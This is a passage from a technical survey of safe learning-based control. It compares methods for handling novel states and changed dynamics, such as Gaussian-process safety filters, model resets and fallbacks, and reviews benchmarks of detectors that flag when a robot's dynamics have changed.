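The novel-state example is the healthy cart towed to speed 5, with the linear model replaced by a GP that uses the common kernel from earlier. The kernel's length scale is 1, and its prior standard deviation is 0.1, about the largest speed change per step in the training data. At speed 5 with the throttle closed, the predicted change is close to zero and σ is close to 0.1, so the band is about ±0.3 per step. The true change of −0.25 lies inside the band, so the bound holds. But the band also allows the cart to speed up with the throttle closed, so the controller can't certify any stopping distance and would not have accelerated the cart to speed 5 itself.

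The linear model would certify that the cart stops within 10.3 metres from speed 5. This certificate is correct here only because the cart's actual friction is proportional to its speed. If friction weakened above speed 3, the certificate could be false at a novel state too.

### Retreating or collecting data at novel states

Several recent methods enforce safety with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set. A safety filter adjusts each command as little as possible while preventing h from falling too fast near zero. When the model is learned, the filter makes a pessimistic estimate of how fast h will change by subtracting a multiple of β·σ from the predicted rate.

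Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, address the case where σ is so large that no command passes this test. Most methods assume that a backup controller can then take over. Theirs instead applies the command with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted rate plus the same multiple of β·σ. It then measures the result, adds it to the GP and checks the filter again. They prove that, if the controller samples often enough, the machine stays safe with high probability and the exploration ends after a limited number of measurements. In simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, the method stayed safe despite starting with no data.

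*Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) triggers data collection before the filter has no safe command left. It also enlarges the command in a safe direction so that the new measurement is informative enough. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) is more cautious. Its method follows only policies that are safe for every model still consistent with the data, and it collects measurements where uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The safe set can grow as the data rule out more models. The system can also retreat under a precomputed backup policy, which intervenes when necessary in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026). This method depends on a well-calibrated GP.

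None of these responses is likely to start when friction falls while the machine is moving at a familiar speed. The uncertainty is low, so the filter still finds commands that pass, and nothing prompts the controller to explore. Earlier data may even have ruled out the model that now describes the machine. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in robust adaptive filters, where the set of admissible parameters shrinks as measurements accumulate and does not expand again after a change.

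### Two triggers for updating the model

*Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* (Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) studies a controller that uses a GP to cancel a machine's own dynamics and then steers the machine along a desired path. For the cart, let r be the actual speed minus the desired speed, k the controller's gain and e the model's error in acceleration. Then r changes at the rate e − k·r, so the speed error is guaranteed to shrink while |e| < k·|r|.

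Umlauft and Hirche's main rule replaces the unknown error with its bound and updates the model when β·σ ≥ k·|r|. If measurements are noise-free and the dynamics are fixed, the tracking error goes to zero with high probability. An alternative rule uses the measured error and updates when |e| ≥ k·|r|. It doesn't need the probabilistic bound, but it requires continuous, exact measurements of acceleration. Digital sensors can't provide these, so Umlauft and Hirche include the rule mainly for completeness.

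The first rule responds to novel states, where σ is large, but a change in the dynamics can make it less likely to trigger an update. Suppose k = 2, the desired speed is 1, and friction rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The cart settles at speed 0.91, where both |e| and k·|r| are 0.18. With the band from the stopping example, β·σ is only 0.011 there, so no update follows. Before the change, r was near zero and a much smaller σ would have triggered an update, but the model's larger error has raised the threshold. The second rule triggers as soon as friction rises, because |e| jumps to 0.2 while r is still near zero.

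Umlauft and Hirche also prove that the first rule still works if each update deletes all older data, a step meant to save computation. On a changed machine, the deletion would also remove the stale data, but only if an update occurred.

### Discarding old data when an observation conflicts with it

Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, base the decision to discard data on a measured outcome. Bayesian optimisation searches for the settings that give the best result and uses a GP to predict the result of each setting. Their algorithm compares every new result y with the prediction, and it resets the dataset if

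|y − μ(x)| > √ρ·(σ(x) + σₙ), where ρ = 2 ln(π²t²/(3δ))

Here σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise and t is the number of observations since the last reset. If the GP's assumptions hold and the function never changes, the chance of ever exceeding this threshold is at most δ.

The earlier example of a machine whose outcome changes from 0 to 1 shows the benefit of a reset. After ten observations of 0, σ is 0.032 and σₙ is 0.1, so with δ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.54. The first observation of 1 exceeds it. The algorithm keeps only that observation, and the GP then predicts 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Without a reset, ten observations of 1 moved the prediction only halfway from 0 to 1.

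The test would usually miss a change from 0 to 0.3, although it is three times the noise. Each new observation also pulls the GP's mean towards 0.3, so later conflicts are smaller. A CUSUM on a frozen model's residuals would detect the same change in two or three steps. The test is also local, as Brunzema and colleagues point out, because it can detect a change only at the setting just tried.

Brunzema and colleagues tuned a controller for a simulated cart that balances a pole and raised the friction in its bearing by a factor of 2.5 at step 100. Their method performed best over 50 runs. One competitor reduced the influence of old data at a preset rate, so that the assumed correlation with results from 100 steps earlier was about 0.22. This suits steady drift better than a single jump. The GP in this experiment predicted a controller's performance, not the machine's next state, and the theorem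 bounds lost performance but does not guarantee safety. The same test could still compare a dynamics model's prediction with the observed next state.

Resetting the model by discarding its data raises the uncertainty σ almost everywhere, so the methods for novel states can respond. But the safety filter may then have no certified command. If the controller discards its data when the cart is 4.10 metres from the wall at speed 2, a single new measurement won't certify a stop. The controller needs a fallback that does not depend on the discarded data.

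### Checking a guarantee during flight

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, combined a fallback with a running check on the model. They start from a simple physical model and treat everything it leaves out as a disturbance d(x). A GP estimates the disturbance and gives a 95% interval at each state. A numerical method then uses the worst disturbance in each interval to compute a safety value V for each state and a safe policy that raises V as much as possible. Where V is positive, a learning controller can act freely.

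Recomputing V takes seconds or minutes, so Fisac and colleagues check the old interval in the meantime. After each measurement, they compute the probability λ that d(x) still lies inside it. This probability starts at 0.95. If λ falls below a chosen threshold, the safe policy takes over, even if the machine is well inside the safe set.

The measured disturbances change λ by moving the GP's mean. If the standard deviation stays about the same, moving the mean by one standard deviation lowers λ to 0.83, by two to 0.48, and by three to 0.15.

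It is slow where old data are plentiful, because those data keep the mean from shifting quickly. With a thousand old measurements at one state and a change as large as the noise, λ takes about 66 new measurements to fall to 0.5, whereas the CUSUM described earlier takes about ten steps.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. It followed a slow up-and-down path, and they assumed a disturbance of at most 2 m/s² in either direction. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor, which had a stronger effect at low altitude. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With the check, the safe policy took over near the floor and kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. They show one trajectory for each condition, which demonstrates the mechanism but not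 how often it works.

In another flight, neither the air nor the vehicle had changed, but a GP fitted to the first ten seconds of data was too optimistic. The same check repeatedly stopped the vehicle from descending until a new model fitted to 20 seconds of data replaced the old one. The check can respond to a false bound without identifying its cause.

The safe policy also comes from the old model, so it might not work after a change. Fisac and colleagues prove that it still works if, for some value α, the old interval remains correct at every state where V = α. The safe policy then keeps a machine that starts with V ≥ α from dropping below α. This probably explains the success with the fan, whose effect faded with height and left a region where the old model was still accurate. In the stopping example, by contrast, the cart's friction falls at every speed, and the cart hits the wall even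 when it follows the safe policy and closes the throttle.

### Matching the response to the mismatch

| | Novel states | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **β·σ** | Grows, if the kernel suits the machine | Stays the same at familiar pairs |
| **Certificate** | Usually true, but may permit no action | May be false but permits the same actions as before |
| **Useful response** | Return to familiar states, or collect data at the new ones | Use a fallback, discard stale data and identify the dynamics again |
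| **Response that can backfire** | Discarding data that are still correct | Returning to familiar states and relying on the old model |

A large residual alone is not enough to choose the right response. If the cart's governor cuts the motor at speed 5, the linear model's error there could trigger a reset that discards accurate data about speeds from 0 to 2, when returning to those speeds would be better. But if friction has fallen everywhere, the old model will underestimate stopping distances at those speeds too. When the cause is unclear, the controller should first use the fallback, provided it works under both explanations, and keep the old data until a test at a familiar speed shows whether they still apply.

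Collecting new data also helps after a change, as long as the model doesn't average it with the old data. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the GP when conditions change slowly, so that older measurements count for less. The model's uncertainty then grows as the data age, whether or not the machine has changed.

### Bounding the change in advance

Robust control allows for a change from the start, so it doesn't need to detect one. Suppose an engineer can guarantee that the cart's friction will never fall below 0.25. The controller then allows a stopping distance of v/0.25 metres, or 8 metres from speed 2. This prevents the collision, but a healthy cart always stops 4 metres short of the wall. If only 4.10 metres of track are available, the cart cannot go faster than about 1.03. The guarantee also fails if the assumed limit is wrong, since at b = 0.2 the cart needs 10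 metres. The drift term in Iten and colleagues' error bound likewise requires a limit on the change.

Experiments show the same drawback. In physical tests described in *Neural Barriers* (2026), a robust barrier controller followed an overly conservative path, while an adaptive one violated the safety limits when the dynamics changed drastically. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates an abrupt change and compares two model predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead. The one with a fixed model had a lasting tracking error, while the robust one could still satisfy its constraints but remained conservative.

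AL-Sunni and colleagues' filter can be set anywhere between these extremes. It stores a bank of candidate models and sums each one's squared prediction errors over the last W steps. It keeps every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest, and permits only commands that satisfy the barrier condition for every model it keeps. With η = 0 it uses only the best-fitting model, and with a large enough η it becomes a robust filter for the whole bank.

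Suppose the cart's bank has only two models, b = 0.5 and b = 0.25, and the window is ten steps. While the healthy cart runs at speed 2 and full throttle, the second model is wrong by 0.05 per step, so its total squared error over the window is 0.025 higher than the first model's, ignoring noise. A tolerance η of 0.025 or more keeps the second model in use, and the filter then requires the full 8 metres. With η = 0, the filter allows only 4 metres. If friction falls as the throttle closes, the b = 0.5 model still fits the window best until the sixth step after the change.

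A positive tolerance also helps when recent data can't distinguish between models. For example, a payload leaves no residual while the cart cruises, so the filter keeps every mass in its bank and assumes the worst one.

In simulations with sudden wind reversals and an unknown payload, a quadrotor using the filter stayed safe and reached the goal from every random starting point, while the adaptive and robust alternatives succeeded in 0 to 88% of cases. The filter's safety proof requires the retained set to include at least one model that doesn't overestimate how safe the real machine is. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a sufficient tolerance η exists if the bank contains such a model, but the controller can't compute the smallest sufficient value, so they choose η by experiment.

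## Simulation experiments with unfamiliar states

In a simulator, researchers can change the policy while keeping the physics fixed, so only the distribution of states and actions shifts. They can also compute the true next state for any state-action pair and measure the model's error directly.

Most of these experiments come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded data. Many offline methods fit a dynamics model to the data and train the policy on the model's predictions. The policy tends to move towards states where the model overestimates the reward, for example by predicting that a robot can run impossibly fast. To discourage this, the methods subtract a penalty from the reward wherever an input-only signal is high.

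### Six penalties compared with the true error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well such penalties track the model's true error on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Their data came from D4RL, a public collection of recordings of policies ranging from random to expert.

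The researchers created unfamiliar inputs in two ways. In the first test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and evaluated it on the same robot's other datasets. In the second, they trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty and kept the five whose predicted reward most exceeded their real reward. They ran these policies in the model, set the simulator to each state the policies reached, applied the same action, and recorded the true next state. The error in both tests was the mean squared difference between the predicted and true next states.

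The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each penalty and this error. The correlation is 1 if the penalty ranks the errors in exactly the right order and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise of any member | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
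| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The last two penalties compare whole predicted distributions. One samples a next state from one ensemble member and measures how much that state's log-likelihood varies across the ensemble. The other compares a random member's distribution with the combined distribution of the remaining members. None of the six penalties uses the true next state, so all are input-only.

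The ensemble variance adds the members' average predicted noise to the spread of their mean predictions, so it measures more than disagreement. The largest difference between two members' predictions measures only disagreement, and it ranks the errors almost as well. Predicted noise also ranks them fairly well. Because these simulators are deterministic, that noise must reflect how badly the networks fit.

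On HalfCheetah, the best correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the policies exploited the model, which is the situation the penalties are meant for. Some states in this test may also be artifacts of the model that no real run would reach.

Lu and colleagues then used the penalties as detectors. The ensemble standard deviation detected the largest 10% of one-step errors with an AUROC of 0.90, but detected the 10% of pairs furthest from the training data with an AUROC of only 0.79, so it tracked the model's error more closely than it tracked novelty. The largest 1% of errors were harder to isolate. The AUROC was 0.93, but the average precision, which summarises how many alarms are correct, was only 0.25, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

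These results say nothing about changed dynamics, because the robots' masses, friction and motors were the same throughout.

### Later tests of ensembles

In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) studied a pendulum whose state has two components, so they could map the whole state space. They trained an ensemble on spiral-shaped trajectories and plotted its disagreement next to its true error. The areas of low disagreement coincided with the areas of low error, and error grew with distance from the data. They give maps for this example but no correlation. On Humanoid, a much more complex simulated robot, policy training diverged when they replaced their disagreement measure with a one-versus-rest measure from the same 2020 work as Lu and colleagues' leave-one-out penalty. This result is consistent with the near-zero correlations in the table.

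A 2026 comparison in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* suggests that disagreement also predicts error better than distance does. The paper reports a further test of its combined score, an equal mix of disagreement and closeness to the training data, on two other families of models and one simulated task, without refitting. The test measured error after five steps, in features that the models had learned.

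| Score | TD-MPC2 models | LeWorldModel models |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance to the training data | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The mix did slightly worse than disagreement alone in both families, so its earlier advantage did not carry over.

Ensemble disagreement can rank errors well but badly underestimate their size. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined a published ensemble for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Over 20 separate stretches of walking data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.83 at one step. But the disagreement was 8.3 times smaller than the error, and only 16% of the true values were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

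These were ordinary walking data, possibly the same data the model was trained on, so the shortfall appeared even without deliberately unfamiliar states. Singh also trained similar ensembles and tested them on unseen episodes. Their average one-step error was 3.8 times their average spread, whereas the ratio for a calibrated normal distribution is 0.8.

A constant shortfall in σ matters little for a reward penalty, because the user can increase the penalty's weight. It matters much more for a safety filter that treats β·σ as a bound on the error. The published ensemble's σ would have to be 6.6 times larger just to cover 68% of the true values at one step.

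### A diffusion model as a novelty detector

Some detectors learn what the training data look like and don't need a dynamics model. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. The model learns from the recorded actions, with the state as an extra input. To score a state-action pair, the method adds random noise to the action, has the network reconstruct it, and measures the distance between the reconstruction and the original, which should be small for familiar actions and large for unusual ones. A second diffusion model scores states in the same way.

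To create a test with known labels, Wang and colleagues took 5,000 state-action pairs from D4RL and made a copy of each with Gaussian noise added to the action. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on familiar pairs.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Perturbed actions detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.2% | 0.964 |
| 1 | 96.6% | 0.998 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.000 |

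In each case, 43 of the 5,000 original pairs caused false alarms.

The perfect result in the last row is not very informative. D4RL's locomotion robots accept commands between −1 and 1, so noise of 5 puts nearly every action outside that range, and a simple range check would catch it. The smallest perturbation is a more realistic test, and the detector missed 42% of the actions in that case.

The labels also record only whether Wang and colleagues added noise to an action. Because the labels don't measure how wrong a dynamics model was at the perturbed actions, an AUROC of 0.998 here can't be compared with Lu and colleagues' 0.90 for large model errors. Wang and colleagues left the states unchanged, so the table does not test the detector on unfamiliar states.

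### Ensemble members that agree and are wrong

Disagreement can be too low when ensemble members share parameters. The five members of the ANYmal ensemble differ only in small output layers, and each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. If the shared part of the network misses something about an unfamiliar state, the output layers cannot recover it and may all make the same mistake.

Singh compared this design with five fully separate networks on four held-out stretches of data. For one-step predictions, the squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied for the shared design and 2.6 times for the separate networks. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. They were still overconfident, possibly because networks of the same type have some of the same limitations.

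Lu and colleagues suggest that a related problem, feature collapse, may explain why their penalties detected distance from the data less well than they detected model error. In feature collapse, a network converts an input far from the data into nearly the same internal features as a familiar one, so its later layers cannot distinguish the two.

Over several prediction steps, a model can also move its own inputs back towards familiar states. *Biased Dreams* studied models that learn a compact state from images and then predict many steps ahead without new observations. From unfamiliar starting points, the predictions drifted towards well-covered regions of the learned state space. Disagreement fell there, although the predicted motion still differed from the true motion. With an ensemble that used HalfCheetah's physical state, however, predictions became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

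This failure occurs only when a model runs on its own predictions, so it should not affect one-step prediction from measured states. The experiment also used only unfamiliar starting points where the members disagreed strongly, so it did not test novel states where they agreed from the start.

### Distances in many dimensions

Scores based on distance or density become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a million training points are spread evenly over a unit square. A new point in the square is typically about 0.0005 from its nearest neighbour and about 0.5 from a randomly chosen training point, a thousandfold difference. HalfCheetah has 17 state components and 6 action components. In a 23-dimensional unit cube with the same number of points, the nearest neighbour is about 0.8 away and a random point about 2, so a familiar point looks almost as isolated as an unfamiliar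 one.

Real data are less spread out than this because a robot's joints move together, but the choice of distance measure still matters. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls straight-line distance between state-action pairs "usually a bad choice" and instead measures distance in the internal features of a learned forward model, so the dynamics affect which pairs count as close.

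*SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the straight-line distance but adds the predicted next state to the vector before searching for its nearest neighbours. The score is still input-only, because the next state comes from the model. The paper reports more accurate uncertainty estimates than ensembles give on D4RL, which conflicts with the weak results for distance in the 2026 comparison. The two studies used different distances, models and prediction horizons, so neither shows which kind of score is better in general.

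Reconstruction scores can also work poorly when there are many dimensions. Wang and colleagues found that a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of network in Prashant and colleagues' detector, was poor at identifying unfamiliar actions in the D4RL locomotion tasks. They attribute this to overly smooth reconstructions, which hide unusual details. Their diffusion model did better on every dataset in the comparison.

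### Novel inputs that the model predicts well

A novelty alarm is unhelpful if the model extrapolates correctly, as the linear model of the cart does at speed 5. In one stretch of a Hopper run, Lu and colleagues found that predictions were accurate for state-action pairs unlike anything in the training data, while in another stretch they were wrong for pairs that closely resembled it. A distance score would have raised a false alarm in the first stretch and missed the errors in the second.

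Qiao and colleagues want to compare the model with the true dynamics, but they don't know the true dynamics, so they substitute "dataset dynamics" that give every unrecorded transition a probability of zero. Their derivation therefore counts a prediction far from the data as uncertain even when it is correct.

Wang and colleagues try to separate harmful novelty from harmless novelty. Their method predicts the result of each unfamiliar action and penalises the action only if the next state is also unfamiliar or looks worse than the result of the best familiar action. Policies trained this way scored higher than policies trained with a penalty on all unfamiliar actions on six of nine locomotion datasets, and lower on three. The largest gain was from 58.8 to 61.9, on a HalfCheetah dataset. This is mixed evidence that penalising all unfamiliar actions is too strict. The method also relies on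 the dynamics model to predict the results of unfamiliar actions accurately.

Wang and colleagues also tried to guard against bad predictions by using an ensemble of five dynamics models. They treated an action as harmful if the models' disagreement exceeded the 99th percentile of its values on the training data. Fewer than 5% of actions exceeded this threshold, and the policy did not improve noticeably. They suggest that the model already generalises well to moderately unfamiliar actions, or that five members are too few to reveal its uncertainty.

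Low disagreement is also ambiguous in Wang and colleagues' simplest example, where an agent moves along a line by choosing a step between −1 and 1. The five networks in an ensemble often disagreed little about steps that were missing from the data, and Wang and colleagues count these cases as missed detections. But if the next position is just the old one plus the step, the networks could all have learned that rule and agreed because they were right. Comparing their predictions with the true next positions would show whether they were.

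## Simulation experiments with changed dynamics

Another group of experiments changes the physics of a simulator partway through a run, for example by strengthening gravity or weakening a motor, and records which warning scores rise. The policy keeps controlling the machine after the change, so the machine also visits different states. Most of these experiments therefore measure how the scores respond to changed dynamics and novel states together.

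### The first benchmarks

Danesh and Fern built their benchmark in 2021 because researchers had no shared set of tests for changed dynamics. They used seven simulated machines, including CartPole, LunarLander and the four-legged Ant. For each machine, they recorded 10,000 normal runs and another 1,000 runs with each of eight faults, which began at a random time. Four faults corrupted the sensors, and the other four changed the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, or different lengths, masses or engine powers. They kept the faults mild because a fault that makes the machine fall over immediately is trivial to detect and leaves no time for a warning.

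Averaged over four prediction models, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics, depending on the machine. Danesh and Fern concluded that changed dynamics are harder to detect. Fault sizes may explain part of this gap. On the four walking machines, gravity rose by at most 7%. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the sensor noise had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, although four of the six readings are sines and cosines, which never exceed 1. The sensor scores may also be too high. On three machines, the best model averaged 1.000 over the four sensor faults, which requires a perfect score on each, but Danesh and Fern write that slow sensor drift was clearly harder to detect than the other three.

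The alarms were not yet useful. They came on average five to seven steps after a change in dynamics, but they also sounded on 10 to 18% of normal steps. If alarms sounded at random on one step in eight, the first would come about eight steps after the change. On CartPole, random alarms with the same false-alarm rate would have come slightly sooner than the real ones.

Two years later, Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, the nearest-sample detector described earlier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They defined detection as finding severe perturbations of the decision process. In their new tests, they scaled or shifted the actions, added noise to them, changed the body's mass, or applied an outside force, each at a minor and a severe level. PEDM performed about as well as Danesh and Fern's best detector on the older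 benchmark and better on almost all the new tests. It became the standard detector for changed dynamics. Prashant and colleagues later objected that a method that detects perturbed transitions cannot identify unfamiliar states as the cause of a failure.

In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM again in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. Their results show that PEDM's reputation rested largely on how well it detected severe changes. On CartPole, it scored between 0.90 and 1.00 for severe changes but only between 0.59 and 0.82 for minor ones. On Reacher, a simulated arm, it scored at least 0.95 for four of the five severe changes but only 0.56 for the fifth, a change in mass.

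Other simulated faults make random noise correlated over time. In the simplest test, the observation is only noise. Each value is independent of earlier ones until the fault begins. After that, each value depends on an earlier one, but the average and spread stay the same. A model trained on independent noise learns to predict the average every time, so its residuals have the same distribution before and after the fault, and no score computed from a single residual can do better than 0.5. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50 in the two versions of this test. The fault changes how one state leads to the next, but detecting it requires comparing residuals from different steps.

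Their detector, DEXTER, computes 794 statistics for each component of the state over windows of ten steps, then measures how easily random splits of the data isolate the result. It scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the pure-noise test.

### Detection with two statistics

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. For each component of the state, the first is its mean over the last ten steps. The second compares the latest value x₁₀ with the nine before it:

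k = s·exp(−d/σ²), where d = (x₁₀ − x₁)² + … + (x₁₀ − x₉)²

The constants s and σ set the scale. The value of k is close to s when the component has hardly moved and close to zero when it has moved a lot. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and twenty minutes for DEXTER.

DEEDEE scored higher than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and higher than DEXTER in 16. Like DEXTER, it receives no actions and makes no predictions, but it uses windows of successive states, which the proof about input-only scores does not cover.

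It did much worse on severe changes to Reacher's dynamics.

| Severe change to Reacher | PEDM | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled actions | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Noise on the actions | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Constant offset on the actions | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Body mass | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Outside force | 0.98 | 0.65 |

DEEDEE's scores also hardly depend on the type or severity of the fault. On Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object to a target, nine of its ten scores were between 0.83 and 0.85. A detector that responds to a fault should usually score higher when the fault is more severe. DEXTER scored higher on the minor version than on the severe one in nine of ten comparisons on CartPole and Reacher. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to DEXTER's ten-step windows, which make it slow to respond.

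Another possible explanation is that the scores partly reflect the time step rather than the fault. Both papers compare the steps after a fault with earlier steps of the same run. An arm moving towards a target is in a different place late in the run even if nothing is wrong. DEEDEE's first statistic is the arm's average position and speed over the window. On Reacher, this statistic alone scored between 0.63 and 0.70, while the second alone scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Running the detector on fault-free runs would show how much of its score comes from the time step.

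### Comparing the same time step

Mittag and colleagues included such a check in OOD-RL-Bench, their July 2026 benchmark. Suppose a "detector" outputs only the number of steps since the start of the run. If a fault begins at step 166, every step from then on scores higher than every earlier one, so comparing the steps before and after the fault gives a perfect AUROC of 1. Splitting the run at the same step would give the same AUROC even if no fault had occurred.

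A matched-time comparison uses a second run with the same random seed and no fault, and measures how well the scores from step 166 onwards separate the faulty run from the healthy one. The step counter produces the same numbers in both runs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Any trend that healthy runs share cancels in the same way.

The problem was common among real detectors. Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous and computed each detector's AUROC. Although these runs contained no anomalies, a detector that estimates how fast neighbouring trajectories separate scored 0.812, and PEDM, ensemble disagreement and three others scored between 0.64 and 0.68. When faults were present, switching to matched-time comparison lowered the trajectory-separation detector's average score from 0.901 to 0.539. PEDM's average fell from 0.935 to 0.874 but was still the highest of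 the eight detectors.

These results cast doubt on the absolute scores in the older benchmarks. Danesh and Fern also compared steps within runs, so drift could have raised or lowered their scores by an unknown amount.

### Nine faults on LunarLander

The first results from OOD-RL-Bench come from a single simulated lander with eight state components. At each step, its policy fires the main engine, one of two side engines or no engine. Mittag and colleagues trained one policy, fitted eight detectors to 30 fault-free runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. They applied five of the faults by rewriting the recorded observations and the other four during the run.

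| Fault | Applied | Best detector | AUROC | Delay of that detector, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all sensors | Afterwards | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Afterwards | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Sensor values shuffled in time | Afterwards | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Regime switch | Afterwards | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Delayed observations | Afterwards | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
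| Stuck actuator | During the run | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Scaled dynamics | During the run | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Gradual drift in scale | During the run | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | During the run | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The time-series detector computes summary statistics over a moving window. A delay of 334 steps means the alarm did not sound before the run ended.

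Scaled dynamics is the closest of the nine to a pure change in the rule. At every step, the simulator multiplies the change in the state by 1 + 1.5σ, where the severity σ is between 0 and 1. PEDM's score rose with severity, from 0.608 when the changes were 1.15 times their normal size to 0.826 at 1.6 times and 0.927 at 2.2 times. The table reports the last of these scores, which is for a very large fault.

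The fault is also less realistic than a true change in mass, friction or actuator gain, although it is described as one. A heavier lander accelerates less when its engine fires, but its position still changes at the rate given by its velocity. When the simulator multiplies every change by 2.2, the position changes 2.2 times as fast as the velocity implies. A dynamics model that has learned how position changes with velocity can detect this without any information about the engine.

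PEDM ranked the faulty steps well but raised its alarm very late. Its threshold is the highest score among held-out healthy steps, so a single badly predicted healthy step can set the threshold for every later run. Many faulty steps scored higher than healthy steps at the same time but stayed below the threshold. The time-series detector scored nearly as well on scaled dynamics (0.899) and raised its alarm after 27 steps on average.

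The low score for action-conditioned dynamics may reflect the labels more than the detectors. This fault scales the lander's motion only on steps when the main engine fires, but the benchmark labels every step after the onset as anomalous. Suppose the engine fires on a fraction q of those steps, and a one-step detector ranks all of them above every healthy step. On the remaining steps the lander moves normally, so the detector can only guess, unless the earlier faulty steps have taken the lander somewhere unusual. Its AUROC is then

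q + ½(1 − q) = ½ + q/2

If the engine fired on 27% of the steps, 0.636 would be a perfect result. A better test would label only the steps where the fault was active.

### Six machines and ten policies each

A ranking based on one policy on one machine could easily be unrepresentative. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues published a follow-up with six machines, ten separately trained policies per machine, and fifteen detectors. They added Acrobot, the walking robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a small version of the video game Breakout.

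They also changed how they chose the severity of each fault. For each combination of machine and fault, they measured how much the fault altered the run and picked five severity levels, ranging from the weakest effect to the strongest. They picked the levels before running any detector, so they could not choose ones that favoured a particular detector. They excluded 15 of the 54 combinations for reasons such as a larger severity having a smaller effect. Scaled dynamics made the simulations of the three walking robots unstable at high severity, so results for this fault exist only for LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout.

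The follow-up's new detector, ACTI, fits two models to healthy data. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and the action. The raw score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. ACTI measures how far this difference is from its usual value at that time step of a run and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

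The table gives matched-time AUROC for scaled dynamics, averaged over the five severities. The state-only version of ACTI works the same way but leaves out the action.

| Score | Compares with the observed outcome? | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the state | No | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.835 |
| Kernel density of the state | No | 0.602 | 0.554 | 0.784 |
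| Ensemble disagreement | No | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.843 |
| Error of a single forward model | Yes | 0.686 | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| PEDM | Yes | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.727 |
| ACTI, state-only version | Yes | 0.803 | 0.936 | 0.890 |

The full version of ACTI scored 0.805 on LunarLander and about 0.96 on Acrobot.

The results on these two machines are close to what the proof about input-only scores predicts. The three scores that ignore the outcome stayed between 0.536 and 0.602, even though the altered machine kept running for hundreds of steps and could have reached new states. Ensemble disagreement on LunarLander was barely above chance, with a 95% interval of 0.504 to 0.576.

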